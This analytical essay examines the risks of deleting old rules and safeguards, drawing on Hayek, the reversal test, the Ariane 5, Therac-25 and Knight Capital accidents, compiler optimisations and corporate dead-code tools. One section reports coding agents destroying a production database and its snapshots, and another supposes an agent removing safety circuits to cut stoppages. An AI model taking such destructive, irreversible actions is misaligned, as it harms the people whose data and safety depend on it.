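Shah and colleagues mention another gap, which is that the algorithm would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because people didn't put it there. A rule can also protect people by accident. Suppose the firm sends payouts in a nightly batch because its first computer was slow, and the delay happens to give sellers time to report a stolen password. An optimiser that relies on evidence of choice would miss the value of the delay, because nobody chose it for that purpose.

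The simulated worlds were tiny, and the researchers supplied a full account of how they worked and a list of features that might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extended the method to more complex environments, but it still needs a simulator, and a payments firm has none that includes the thieves who target it. Shah and colleagues also suggest that when the inferred preferences conflict with the instructions, the robot might do better to ask Alice. The firm's agent could sensibly do the same, by reporting that staff had made these calls for years and asking what they were for.

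### Hayek on knowledge that nobody can state

The staff who make the calls might know things about the hold that no database contains. The economist Friedrich Hayek used the importance of such knowledge to argue against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He held that much of what keeps an economy running is knowledge of particular circumstances, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central authority, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in ways that matter to a decision. An average payout time, for example, does not distinguish a seller who has switched banks from one who sounded frightened on the phone.

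Hayek wanted to leave such decisions to people on the spot. He accepted that they also need information from elsewhere, and thought that prices supply much of it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without knowing why. But a prevented fraud has no price, so the payments agent gets no similar signal that it is about to give up something valuable. An AI agent can read call notes and emails on a scale that a planner in 1945 could not, but it still lacks whatever the staff have never written down.

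Hayek later applied the idea to inherited rules. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), in a passage reprinted in *Hayek* (2019), he wrote that people fit into society by obeying rules they "never made" and have never understood as they understand the things they manufacture. According to ISI's *Hayek on the Role of Reason in Human Affairs*, he thought such rules develop by trial and error over generations. People learn them by imitation, and useful ones persist because they help people survive. A long-lived rule may therefore reflect more trials than any individual could make, even if nobody can explain it.

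Hayek's position is more cautious than Chesterton's because it implies that a rule's recorded purpose may be only part of what the rule does, and that nobody may ever have known the rest. He accepted reasoning about rules but thought people should recognise its limits.

How much this supports an old rule depends on how the rule came about. Requiring two people to approve a large payment may reflect the kind of wisdom Hayek had in mind, because many organisations have tried various arrangements and suffered from the bad ones. The payout hold is unlikely to, because one engineer wrote it after one theft and it has not competed with alternatives. Even over long periods, selection can favour rules for bad reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek*, he saw cultural evolution as partly driven by fashion and accidental shocks.

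Hayek gives good reason not to assume that a rule is useless just because nobody can explain it or the agent's figures show no benefit. His argument is much weaker support for assuming that a rule is useful just because it is old, particularly in a firm whose code has never faced a serious test.

### The charge of status quo bias

A critic might call the defence of old rules a prejudice in favour of whatever exists. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the present state. One of their examples is a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Both groups were offered the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred what they had, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper,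 less reliable service that the other group received. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred what they had, and only 5.8 per cent wanted the more reliable option.

Writing about human enhancement, Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad, they would ask whether decreasing it would be good. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad should explain why the present amount is better than any nearby. If a quantity can take many values, only a few will be better than those around them, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of those few.

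The test works well on the settings of a rule. Suppose the payout hold applies to amounts above 10,000. A manager who opposes both 9,000 and 11,000 should be able to explain what is special about 10,000, but the engineer may have chosen it only because it is a round number. Similar questions could expose arbitrary time limits, spending limits and retention periods across the firm.

The reversal test is less useful for deciding whether the hold should exist, because Bostrom and Ord restrict it to continuous quantities and a hold is either present or absent. The firm could treat the number of phone calls as the quantity and ask whether two would be better than one. But it would be no great coincidence if one were best, since the first call stops most thieves and a second mainly annoys sellers.

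They also describe several good answers to the test. One is that evolution may have tuned the present value, which resembles Hayek's defence of inherited rules. They give four reasons to be cautious about this answer, which also apply to organisations. The environment may have changed, as it did when Levi's bad chromate ran out. Old trade-offs may no longer apply. For example, a manual check may date from a time when an automatic one was too expensive. Trial and error may never have found the best option. Finally, evolution selects for reproduction, not human welfare, just as a rule may survive in a firm because it protects the department that runs it.

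Another good answer is that the burden of changing over would outweigh the benefit, even if the new arrangement were better. Bostrom and Ord offer a second test to address this. In their example, a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and people use a safe, permanent treatment to cancel the effect. Years later the poison disappears, and intelligence starts to rise above its old level. If it would be absurd to put poison back in the water to stop the rise, then the treatment would probably have been worth having even without the poison.

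A firm could reason in the same way about a check it added during a wave of fraud. If it would not remove the check now that the wave has passed, perhaps it should have had the check all along. But this reasoning is less convincing for rules than for poison, because putting poison in the water would take a deliberate act, whereas a firm can keep an obsolete check by forgetting about it. The test works only if somebody has considered removing the check and can explain why that would be a mistake.

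Bostrom and Ord also accept risk as a reason not to make a change, if its expected losses exceed its expected gains. This is the best defence of the payout hold, even for a manager who suspects herself of status quo bias. On the figures above, she would need to be almost 99 per cent sure that the hold was waste before deleting it made sense. The same reasoning is a weak defence of an unexplained approval step for the office newsletter, because deleting that step would probably cause a misprint at worst.

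## What accident investigations show

The payments firm's losses are invented, but investigators have documented real ones in detail. Three of the best-known cases are a rocket that broke up on its first flight, a radiation machine that gave patients fatal overdoses, and a trading firm that lost over $460 million in a morning. In all three, engineers reused old software in new conditions. The makers of the radiation machine also left out safeguards that an older model had. In the other two cases, an old function that nobody needed any more caused much of the trouble.

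### A pointless function on Ariane 5

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket swerved, broke up and exploded on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence started. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began when a number grew too large for the software to handle.

Ariane 5 had two identical guidance units, one active and one in reserve, with practically the same software as Ariane 4. The software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, and converted it into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. About 37 seconds into the launch sequence, the value passed that limit, the conversion failed, and the reserve unit shut itself down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later and sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight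 data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the force of the air tore the rocket apart.

Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of failure and protected four of them. They did not protect all seven because they aimed to use at most 80 per cent of the guidance computer's capacity. They left out the horizontal bias and two others because they believed that physical limits or a large margin of safety would keep those values small enough.

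On Ariane 4, the flight path kept the horizontal bias within the limit for the first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. The older rocket's flight path had acted as a safeguard, though nobody had designed it as one, much like the payments firm's nightly batch. The engineers lost that safeguard when they moved the software to the faster rocket, even though they deleted no code.

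The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no reference in the source code to the reason for leaving three variables unprotected. Someone reading the code would have seen four protected variables and three unprotected ones, with no indication that the difference depended on how fast the rocket flew. The board praised the programme's documents as complete and traceable, but there were so many that outside reviewers were unlikely to come across the assumption about speed.

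A test could have revealed the problem without any of this history. The board described one that would have worked, in which engineers feed simulated acceleration signals into a guidance unit while a turntable imitates the rocket's rotation. Nobody ran it with Ariane 5's flight path, because the project partners had agreed to leave that path out of the unit's requirements. They had also planned to use real guidance units in full-flight simulations, but in 1992 they chose software models instead, arguing, among other things, that the units would already have passed their own tests. The board accepted the arguments as technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had proved the units fit for Ariane 5.

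The calculation that failed belonged to a function that aligns the guidance unit before launch and produces nothing meaningful after lift-off. More than ten years earlier, engineers had arranged for the function to keep running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, which on Ariane 5 meant about 40 seconds of flight. They did this so the launch team could restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. The arrangement had helped once, on a flight in 1989.

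Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. The engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common, and the board presumed that they thought it unwise to change something that worked well. The board could still explain what the feature had been for, so Chesterton's reformer would have been allowed to remove it. The board's first recommendation was to switch the function off immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run only the software needed during flight.

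Another inherited rule then made the error fatal. The guidance unit had to shut down after any software error, because designers expected errors to come from random hardware faults. Stopping a unit with a broken part and switching to the other makes sense. But both units ran the same software on the same flight, so the number that stopped one also stopped the other. The board recommended that sensors keep sending their best available data.

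### The interlocks missing from the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a Canadian machine that treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. Hospitals installed eleven, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave massive overdoses to six people. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, using lawsuits, government files and correspondence.

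The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had helped build an earlier model, the Therac-20, around a machine that could work without a computer. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent a machine from operating in a dangerous state, and separate circuits that monitored the electron beam. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software and decided not to duplicate all the older hardware protection. Leveson and Turner observed that companies were increasingly doing this, because they thought hardware backups were not worth the expense or because they trusted software more.

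The danger came from switching between the two kinds of treatment. X-rays require a far stronger beam because equipment in the beam's path absorbs much of it. In *Medical Devices*, a later retelling, Leveson writes that X-rays need about 100 times the current. A turntable moves the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the machine fires the strong beam while the turntable is in the wrong position, the patient receives far too much radiation.

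At a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. One part of the program had already set up the beam for X-rays. Another part moved the turntable to the position for electrons, and nothing checked that the two agreed. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose much lower than the operator had requested. She was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to continue.

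The doctor had prescribed 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations suggested that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later. The same thing happened to another patient three weeks after the first accident, and he died on 1 May. The hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced the fault and found that it appeared only when someone edited the prescription fast enough.

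The Therac-20 had the same software error. At a centre in Chicago that used one for teaching, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started, and then not again for months. He worked out that the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions triggered the error, as Leveson and Turner describe. The separate circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance. An AI agent with the goal of reducing stoppages could easily have chosen to remove those circuits.

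AECL's engineers presumably knew what interlocks were for in general, but they seem to have missed that the Therac-20's circuits were also keeping an error in its software from causing harm. AECL had reused some of that software in the Therac-25, but its quality assurance manager was apparently unaware of this until the shared error was discovered. Like the phone calls about the payout hold, the circuits had acquired a second function.

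AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justification. The company told users that it had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then clarified that this meant hours of use. A better test would have involved entering and editing prescriptions in every order and at every speed, without hardware that could mask software errors.

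Successful use was also falsely reassuring. The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients on its machine over two years before the first accident. By the rule of three, a clean record of 500 patients is compatible with a risk of up to 0.6 per cent, or about one patient in 167. Even that limit assumes a constant risk, but the Tyler operator had become faster with practice, and speed triggered the error.

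The US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not make the Therac-25 safe and required a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that stops the beam after a single dangerous pulse. Leveson and Turner concluded that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. They also advised designers to record the reason for each decision so that nobody undoes the decision by accident.

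But long use had not made the Therac software safe in a different machine, and Leveson and Turner thought that rewriting old software to get a clean, simple design might often be safer than reusing it.

### Knight Capital's unused code

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its systems began to flood the market with orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, later brought a case against the firm. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened step by step.

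Knight's system split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the market. An old feature called Power Peg had done this using a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped further orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, the firm moved the counter earlier in the program so that another application could use it. Knight didn't notice that this disabled the counter for Power Peg, because it didn't retest the feature.

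No harm followed for seven years, but only because nothing switched Power Peg on. This was not quite a masked deletion, because no second safeguard was blocking the orders.

In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the system's eight servers but missed one, and Knight did not require a second person to check. On 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the flag started Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders because Power Peg's counter no longer worked.

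Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working. This made things worse, because the flag now started Power Peg on those servers as well. The old version had been safe only while nobody used the flag, so going back to it was unsafe here, although that is often a safe way to undo a change.

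The SEC did not establish whether Knight's engineers had forgotten what the counter did for Power Peg. The feature had been idle for two years, so they had little reason to think about it. A retest in 2005 could have revealed the problem, and a second check of the servers in 2012 could have prevented the accident. Before the market opened on the day of the accident, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

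Knight could also have limited the damage without knowing about Power Peg. The SEC criticised it for having no adequate check that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. The firm had missed a chance to consider such checks in October 2011, when it accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. As organisations often do after an accident, it added a rule, in this case a new checklist item. This and its other fixes covered only that accident, and the firm did not ask what else might send bad orders.

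Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under its rule on access to the market.

### When keeping an old function causes the accident

Ariane 5 would have survived the oversized number if engineers had switched off the alignment function at lift-off, and Knight would have avoided its losses if it had deleted Power Peg in 2003. In both cases, leaving the old function alone seemed to need no justification. Keeping an unexplained rule can therefore do more harm than wasting some time and money.

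They also change the calculation for the payments firm. Its pruning tool lost money because each wasteful rule cost only 5,000 a year to keep, well below the roughly 11,100 at which pruning would break even. If each wasteful rule also had a 0.3 per cent chance a year of causing a 2 million loss, as Power Peg did on a larger scale, keeping it would cost another 6,000 a year and the firm would roughly break even.

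A 0.3 per cent chance of an accident each year means one accident in more than 300 years for a single rule, so the rule's records would almost certainly show no sign of danger. But across its 80 wasteful rules, the firm would have an accident about every four years. The danger of keeping a rule can therefore be as hard to see in the records as the benefit of a safeguard.

Usage-based pruning would have flagged Power Peg, which had been idle for nine years. A tool that removes only unreachable code would have left it, because the rest of the program could still call it. Neither tool would have flagged Ariane's alignment function, which ran on every flight. Somebody had to ask what the function's results were used for to see that it was useless after lift-off.

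Deleting old code also carries risks. Knight's accident happened while the firm was replacing Power Peg and giving its flag a new meaning, so missing a single server was enough to cause a disaster. If the new code had used a new flag, the eighth server probably would not have recognised it or started Power Peg. Knight could also have removed the old code and checked all eight servers before introducing the new feature.

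### Recent incidents with coding agents

People made the decisions in all three accidents. Coding agents have since also caused failures, but news reports tend to group quite different ones together.

One case did involve a lost safeguard. *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) relays an account of an AI system that changed the word "break" to "continue" while moving a section of a program from one file to another. In a loop, "break" stops the repetition, while "continue" skips to the next round. The program was supposed to leave the loop after recording an error, but with the change it looped endlessly and crashed the system.

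The word "break", like Knight's counter, was there to stop a process that would otherwise keep going. Its removal appears to have been a copying error, closer to the 23 drops on Levi's instruction card than to the deletion of the payout hold. There is no sign that anybody had forgotten the word's purpose, or that the AI removed it to make the program faster or simpler. A comment explaining the word might not have helped. One reader of Schneier's post suggested running the same automatic tests on the old and new code, which might have caught the change whatever its cause.

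The best-documented deletion of live data in 2026 was mainly a problem of access. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using the coding agent Claude Code to set up a new website when it erased an existing site's database, which held years of course records. Nolan's *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (2026) reports that a mistake in setting up a new laptop had led the software to mix up live parts and duplicates. Claude Code also deleted the recovery snapshots, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, but Amazon's cloud-computing staff later helped Grigorev restore the data.

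Grigorev wrote in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that Claude had advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he combined them to save a small amount of money. He had also let the agent make and carry out changes by itself, and he turned on deletion protection only after the deletion. No forgotten rule was involved, so better records of old decisions would have helped him little. He needed a setting that stopped the agent from destroying a live database, whether or not the agent had identified it correctly.

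In a third case, Amazon's cloud-computing division suffered an outage in December 2025 after engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes, according to a Financial Times report that Nolan describes. Amazon called it a user error. Too little is public to tell whether the agent removed a safeguard or simply had more power than it should have. Nolan also relays a CNBC report about a later meeting on other Amazon outages. An internal document originally cited AI-assisted changes as a factor in those outages, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Whether or not the reference was accurate, its removal shows that an organisation can lose an explanation within days of writing it down.

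### What accident reports leave out

Nobody holds an inquiry when a firm removes an interlock, or deletes code it has left unused for nine years, and nothing goes wrong. Accident reports can therefore show how a lost safeguard leads to harm, but not how often it does. Measuring how often coding agents mistakenly remove safeguards requires controlled experiments.

Hindsight also makes the important detail look more obvious than it was. The need to protect the horizontal bias variable was clear after the explosion, but engineers had earlier considered it and two others and judged all three safe, in a programme whose reviewers dealt with thousands of possible failures. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board acknowledged that such errors are not easy to detect. Anyone looking for the cause of the next accident would have to pick out one bad assumption from many good ones, without knowing that any of them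 was bad.

The sources have their own slants. The SEC was making a legal case about missing controls, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. Leveson notes that nobody ever officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents. In the original article, Leveson and Turner said that they had to infer much about AECL's methods from correspondence and might have filtered the facts unintentionally. They also warned that blaming an accident on a single cause is usually a serious mistake. An account that concentrates on the missing interlocks can easily leave out that, on the day of the first accident at Tyler, the video monitor in the treatment room was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so the operator could not see or hear that the patient was in trouble.

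The three older accidents are also indirect evidence about optimisers, because no automated system chose what to keep or remove. Some of the pressures were similar, such as the 80 per cent target for Ariane's guidance computer. But the people involved had years to think and colleagues to ask, and several organisations jointly approved the decision to leave three variables unprotected. Their failure suggests that human approval is not enough to make an AI agent's deletions safe. Agents might do worse because they can make many more changes in a day than anybody could review, though they might be better at repetitive work. For example, an agent could have retested Power Peg every time somebody changed the counter.

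## Automatic deletion in working software

Compilers were deleting code automatically long before coding agents existed, and nearly all of those deletions are harmless. For example, a compiler drops a calculation if nothing uses the result. But compilers have also removed working safeguards without breaking the rules of the programming language.

### The missing check in Linux

In 2009, a deletion of this kind left a hole in the operating system Linux. The hole was in the tun driver, which lets ordinary programs send and receive network traffic as if they were network hardware. CIRCL's *CVE-2009-1897*, an entry in a catalogue of security flaws, records that somebody with an ordinary account on the machine could use it to gain extra privileges. In simplified form, the important lines were:

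```c
sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

Here `tun` is a pointer, a variable that holds the memory address of some data. The first line fetches an item called `sk` from that address. The other two lines, which should have come first, check whether `tun` is null, meaning that it points to nothing, and stop with an error if it is.

Linux is written mostly in C, which does not define what happens when a program follows a null pointer. Programmers call this undefined behaviour, and a compiler may assume that it never occurs. The check will never find anything wrong if `tun` is valid, and if `tun` is null, the first line has already followed a null pointer, so the language permits any result. Because the check makes no difference in either case, the GCC compiler left it out. Kerin Millar pointed out in a comment on Arch Linux's *CVE-2009-1987 null pointer dereference vulnerability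 in tun_chr_poll()* (2009) that the driver had already followed the pointer by the time it checked it.

A program that follows a null pointer normally crashes, so the loss of the check would usually go unnoticed. But the security researcher Brad Spengler noted that an attacker could put his own data at address zero, where a null pointer leads. The first line would then fetch that data and the driver would use it. Although the check was in the wrong place, it would have stopped the driver before it used the data.

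A reader of the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security news site, thought an oversight had put the lines in the wrong order after a change in how the driver managed its data. If so, the safeguard failed much as Knight Capital's counter did, because somebody changed the surrounding code without thinking about the check.

GCC keeps checks like this one when given the option `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks`. According to the catalogue entry, the hole appears when someone builds Linux without that option. Spengler complained that the omission should have had its own entry, because the tun driver was not the only problem. In the same email discussion, Sabin (2009), in *Linux 2.6.30+/SELinux/RHEL5 test kernel 0day, exploiting the unexploitable*, asked why GCC could detect a seemingly useless check but had no option to warn the programmer about it.

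A warning for every deleted check would not have helped much. Compilers remove huge numbers of checks that really are redundant, such as when two pieces of code test the same pointer one after the other. Programmers would soon have ignored the warnings, as Knight's staff ignored their 97 emails.

### Finding the suspicious deletions

*Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) presents a way to report only the deletions that depend on undefined behaviour. Its tool, Stack, in effect compiles a program twice, first removing only code that is useless whatever happens, then also assuming that undefined behaviour never occurs. Stack reports any code that disappears only the second time. The check in the tun driver is an example, because it is useless only if the program never follows a null pointer.

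Stack found 160 new bugs in widely used programs, and developers confirmed and fixed all of them. A later version of the paper by Wang and colleagues gives 161. Slashdot's *How Your Compiler Can Compromise Application Security* reports that 32 were in the Linux kernel, nine in the database Postgres and five in the programming language Python. The developers of one database program refused to believe their code had bugs, even after examining the instructions Stack picked out.

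Slashdot also reports that Stack found at least one suspicious piece of code in 3,471 of 8,575 software packages (about 40 per cent) from Debian, a version of Linux. These packages had not necessarily all lost a safeguard, because the consequences that Wang and colleagues describe range from wrong results to missing security checks, and a given compiler might keep some of the code that Stack reports.

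University of Washington lecture slides on this work describe the deletions as legal optimisations, not compiler bugs. To prevent them, programmers have to correct their code or give the compiler different instructions.

A reviewer could apply Stack's method to the payout hold. If the hold looks useless only when the reviewer assumes that the bank's name check never fails, the firm should write that assumption down and find out whether it is true.

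### Wiping a password from memory

Compilers can also delete a safeguard from correct code. Suppose a program asks a user for a password, checks it, and then overwrites it in memory with zeros. The programmer added the last step so that a later fault could not expose the password, for example in a file the computer saves after a crash.

The program never reads that part of memory again, so the overwrite is a dead store, a write whose result nothing uses. Compilers routinely remove dead stores to make programs smaller and faster. If the compiler removes this one, the password stays in memory until something else reuses the space.

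No ordinary test would reveal the change, because the program still accepts and rejects the same passwords. The rules of C cover things like a program's output and the files it writes, but not what an attacker might find in the data it leaves in memory. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, secrecy is a feature missing from the objective, and the compiler removes it for a tiny gain in speed.

Programmers can tell the compiler that the overwrite matters. One way is to access the memory through a variable marked `volatile`, which requires the compiler to carry out every read and write. C23, a recent version of C, also has `memset_explicit`, a function for erasing sensitive data. A compiler should keep the erasure even if nothing reads the memory afterwards. The name also serves as documentation, since a programmer who sees `memset_explicit` can guess that somebody wanted the data gone, whereas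 an ordinary `memset` might be there only for tidiness.

`memset_explicit` protects an overwrite only if somebody remembers to use it. The option that keeps null-pointer checks works even if nobody knows which checks matter, but it also keeps the useless ones. For an operating system, that protection may be worth a slightly slower program.

### Company tools that remove unused code

A compiler generally keeps code that might run. Some large companies own a great deal of code that nobody has run for years, so they have built tools that delete more than a compiler would. Norman (2023) explains how Google's tool, Sensenmann, works. Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) describes the company's Systematic Code and Asset Removal Framework (SCARF), which removes code and stored data.

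Uber's Piranha tool removes old feature flags. A feature flag is a switch in an app's code that lets the company turn a feature on or off for chosen users without releasing a new version. According to *Introducing Piranha* (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020), developers often forget to remove the flag once everyone has the feature.

| Tool | What counts as unused | Reported volume |
|---|---|---|
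| Sensenmann | A library that no program includes, or a program with no recorded run for a long time | Over 1,000 deletion changes a week, and nearly 5% of Google's C++ code so far |
| SCARF | Code or data with no references to it and no recorded use | Over 100 million lines of code in five years, and 12.8 million types of data in one year |
| Piranha | A flag that is on for everyone or off for everyone, and that nobody has changed for a set period, such as eight weeks | About 2,000 flags by 2020 |

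The amount of code SCARF has deleted is uncertain. *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) says SCARF removed over 104 million lines "in the last year alone", which is hard to reconcile with the five-year figure. By either number, SCARF is a very large test of automatic deletion.

### How the tools look for signs of use

Sensenmann uses a map of which libraries each program depends on and a log of every time a program runs. If a program hasn't run for a long time, Sensenmann proposes deleting it and any libraries that only it needs.

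Automatic tests make it harder to identify unused code. Google keeps testing a library even if no working program uses it, so the library appears to be active. If Sensenmann counted test runs as use, it could remove only untested code, so it ignores them and treats each library and its tests as a single item. This makes sense for abandoned code, but it also means that Sensenmann can propose deleting a rarely used safeguard that has a test, even though somebody may have written the test because the safeguard was important.

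SCARF also has to find connections that are not obvious from the code. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) gives the example of a program that looks up a web address in a list to decide which code to run. The code for the photos page seems to be in use because it is on the list, but the logs may show that nobody has requested the page. A map of the code also misses connections when a program assembles the name of some code or data as it runs. As a precaution, SCARF also searches for names in plain text. This leaves some useless code in place, which Meta considers a less serious mistake than deleting something useful.

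Any sign of use blocks automatic deletion. For example, Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) explains that one old debugging script can protect a type of data, even if nobody still runs it. Engineers can overrule such signals. They often report that SCARF has treated something unused as active, and rarely the reverse. This is encouraging, but the reports cover only the mistakes that engineers noticed.

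Piranha has less information to work with. A flag that has been on for everyone for months may be a leftover or a kill switch, which engineers keep so that they can turn off a faulty feature before it crashes the whole app. The two look the same in the records. Piranha sends each proposed deletion to the person who created the flag, who can accept it, change it, or mark the flag as still needed. Barik and colleagues acknowledge that this person may have moved to another team or left the company.

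### Approval and recovery

Google also asks a person to review each deletion. Norman writes that it is difficult to make the description of the change short enough to read but detailed enough for a reviewer to judge. Engineers can put code on a list of exceptions, which is useful for programs that serve only as examples or that run where Google can't log them. If a deletion turns out to be wrong, they can restore the code from the company's store of earlier versions.

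Engineers at Meta review many of SCARF's code deletions, but in some programming languages the company trusts the analysis enough to delete code with no human involved. Meta admits some incorrect deletions have reached live systems. It says it has other ways to catch these and takes them very seriously, but does not say how many there have been.

Before deleting stored data, SCARF notifies the responsible team and waits for a set time. If nobody replies, it blocks all access to the data. Any program that still needs the data then gets an error, and engineers can restore access before any data is lost. SCARF deletes the data only after this trial period, and many of Meta's systems also keep backups.

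The trial works well when something fails visibly without the data. It would be much less useful for the payout hold. If the payments firm switched the hold off for a month, payouts would arrive sooner and no program would report an error, even if a thief collected a payout.

Recovery can also be slow. A kill switch lets engineers quickly turn off a faulty feature. If Uber deletes the switch and the feature later starts crashing the app, engineers can put the switch back in the code, but users would probably have to install a new version before it worked.

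### How often the tools are wrong

Norman gives no error rate for Sensenmann, although he says that engineers have accepted more of its deletions as the system has improved. Uber's figures are more useful. Ketkar, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *A Lightweight Polyglot Code Transformation Language*, report on Piranha's successor, which proposed 4,701 flag removals between April and November 2023. Reviewers had acted on 1,727 of them:

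| What reviewers did | Proposals | Share of those acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Merged the deletion | 1,431 | 83% |
| Dropped it because the flag was still needed | 182 | 11% |
| Asked for changes | 114 | 7% |

The tool was wrong about whether a flag was still in use in roughly one case in nine. A flag can look finished in the records while the experiment that uses it is still running.

The other 2,974 proposals had received no response, including 1,410 that had passed every automatic check. Developers dealt with more than 88 per cent of Piranha's proposals when Uber first used it, between December 2017 and May 2019. The comparison is rough because some of the 2023 proposals were recent, but it suggests that a tool can easily propose more deletions than people will review. An agent could create the same backlog far faster.

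Automatic checks caught a different set of mistakes, rejecting 1,979 of the 4,701 proposals. Ketkar and colleagues examined a sample of 233 of the rejected proposals. In 171, the tool had left part of the old code behind. In 23, or about 10 per cent, it had deleted code that the program still needed, which was easy to detect because the program would not compile.

However, a program still compiles without its kill switch, so a reviewer has to know that the switch is still needed. These figures also cover only what happens up to merging, so if a reviewer forgot what a kill switch was for and approved its removal, the deletion would count as a success.

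Reviewers may have their own reasons to approve deletions. Meta's engineers can earn a "Code Cleaner" badge for deleting 100,000 or more lines, according to Mockus, Rigby and colleagues (2025), in *Code Improvement Practices at Meta*. The badge depends on the number of lines deleted, not on whether they were waste. Still, Mockus and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, found that the company's efforts to restructure its code brought substantial gains in quality and speed. Badges may be a sensible way to encourage work that engineers would otherwise put off.

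### Safeguards that leave no record of use

These tools are the best evidence that automatic deletion can work on a large scale. They mostly remove things that nothing uses, and they check for use in more than one way. Many wrong deletions quickly cause an error, and engineers can usually reverse them. The companies also have enough code to justify the effort. Google estimates that automatic deletion has saved tens of times what it cost.

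Deletion can also prevent accidents like Knight Capital's. Barik and colleagues warn that a fault in the flag system could switch on code that everyone thought was obsolete. Piranha deletes a flag together with the code it controls, so a programmer cannot later reuse the flag and unintentionally reactivate the old code.

The usage records are least reliable for things kept for emergencies or rare occasions. A program that rebuilds customer accounts after a disaster, or code that handles an unusual hardware fault, may not have run for three years. A year without use is little evidence of whether either is needed, just as a quiet year is little evidence of whether the payout hold is needed.

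Meta concludes that when a feature serves an event that happens once every few years, deleting the code and building something new next time is usually better. That is reasonable for an event page, because everybody knows when the event is coming. But a firm that has just lost its customer accounts cannot wait while somebody rewrites the recovery program. To keep such a program from being deleted, a firm could put it on a list of exceptions or run it in a practice drill every few months, which would also produce a record of use.

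The payout hold would be safe from all three tools because it runs every day. Even if the engineer had put it behind a flag that was on for every seller, Piranha would remove only the ability to turn it off. If the firm also had an emergency freeze to stop every payout during an attack, but had never used it, the freeze's flag would be off for everyone and untouched for months. Piranha would treat the freeze as a failed experiment and propose deleting it, and its author would have to remember why it was built.

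## Reviews of hospital alerts and government regulations

Software companies mostly use automatic deletion on unused code. Hospitals and governments have a harder task because most of the rules they review are in force, and someone has to decide whether each one is worth keeping. Hospitals can count how often staff act on a rule, but similar records seldom exist for regulations, so their reviewers rely more on legal texts and judgement.

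### Why doctors ignore most alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software compares the order with the patient's record and may show an alert, such as a warning that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy. Some alerts appear at the side of the screen, while interruptive alerts block the doctor's work until she responds.

*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites research showing that each critical-care patient generated about 100 alerts a day, and other research showing that clinicians ignored up to 96 per cent of alerts. In one large hospital system, interruptive alerts for inpatients appeared 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of staff time, or less than five seconds each, which suggests that staff clicked past most of them without much thought.

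The habit of dismissing alerts is more worrying than the 71 hours a month, which is not much for a large hospital system. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler pressed the key to continue because she was used to harmless stoppages, and a doctor who has already dismissed 50 useless alerts that day may dismiss an important one. Removing useless alerts could therefore make the remaining ones more effective.

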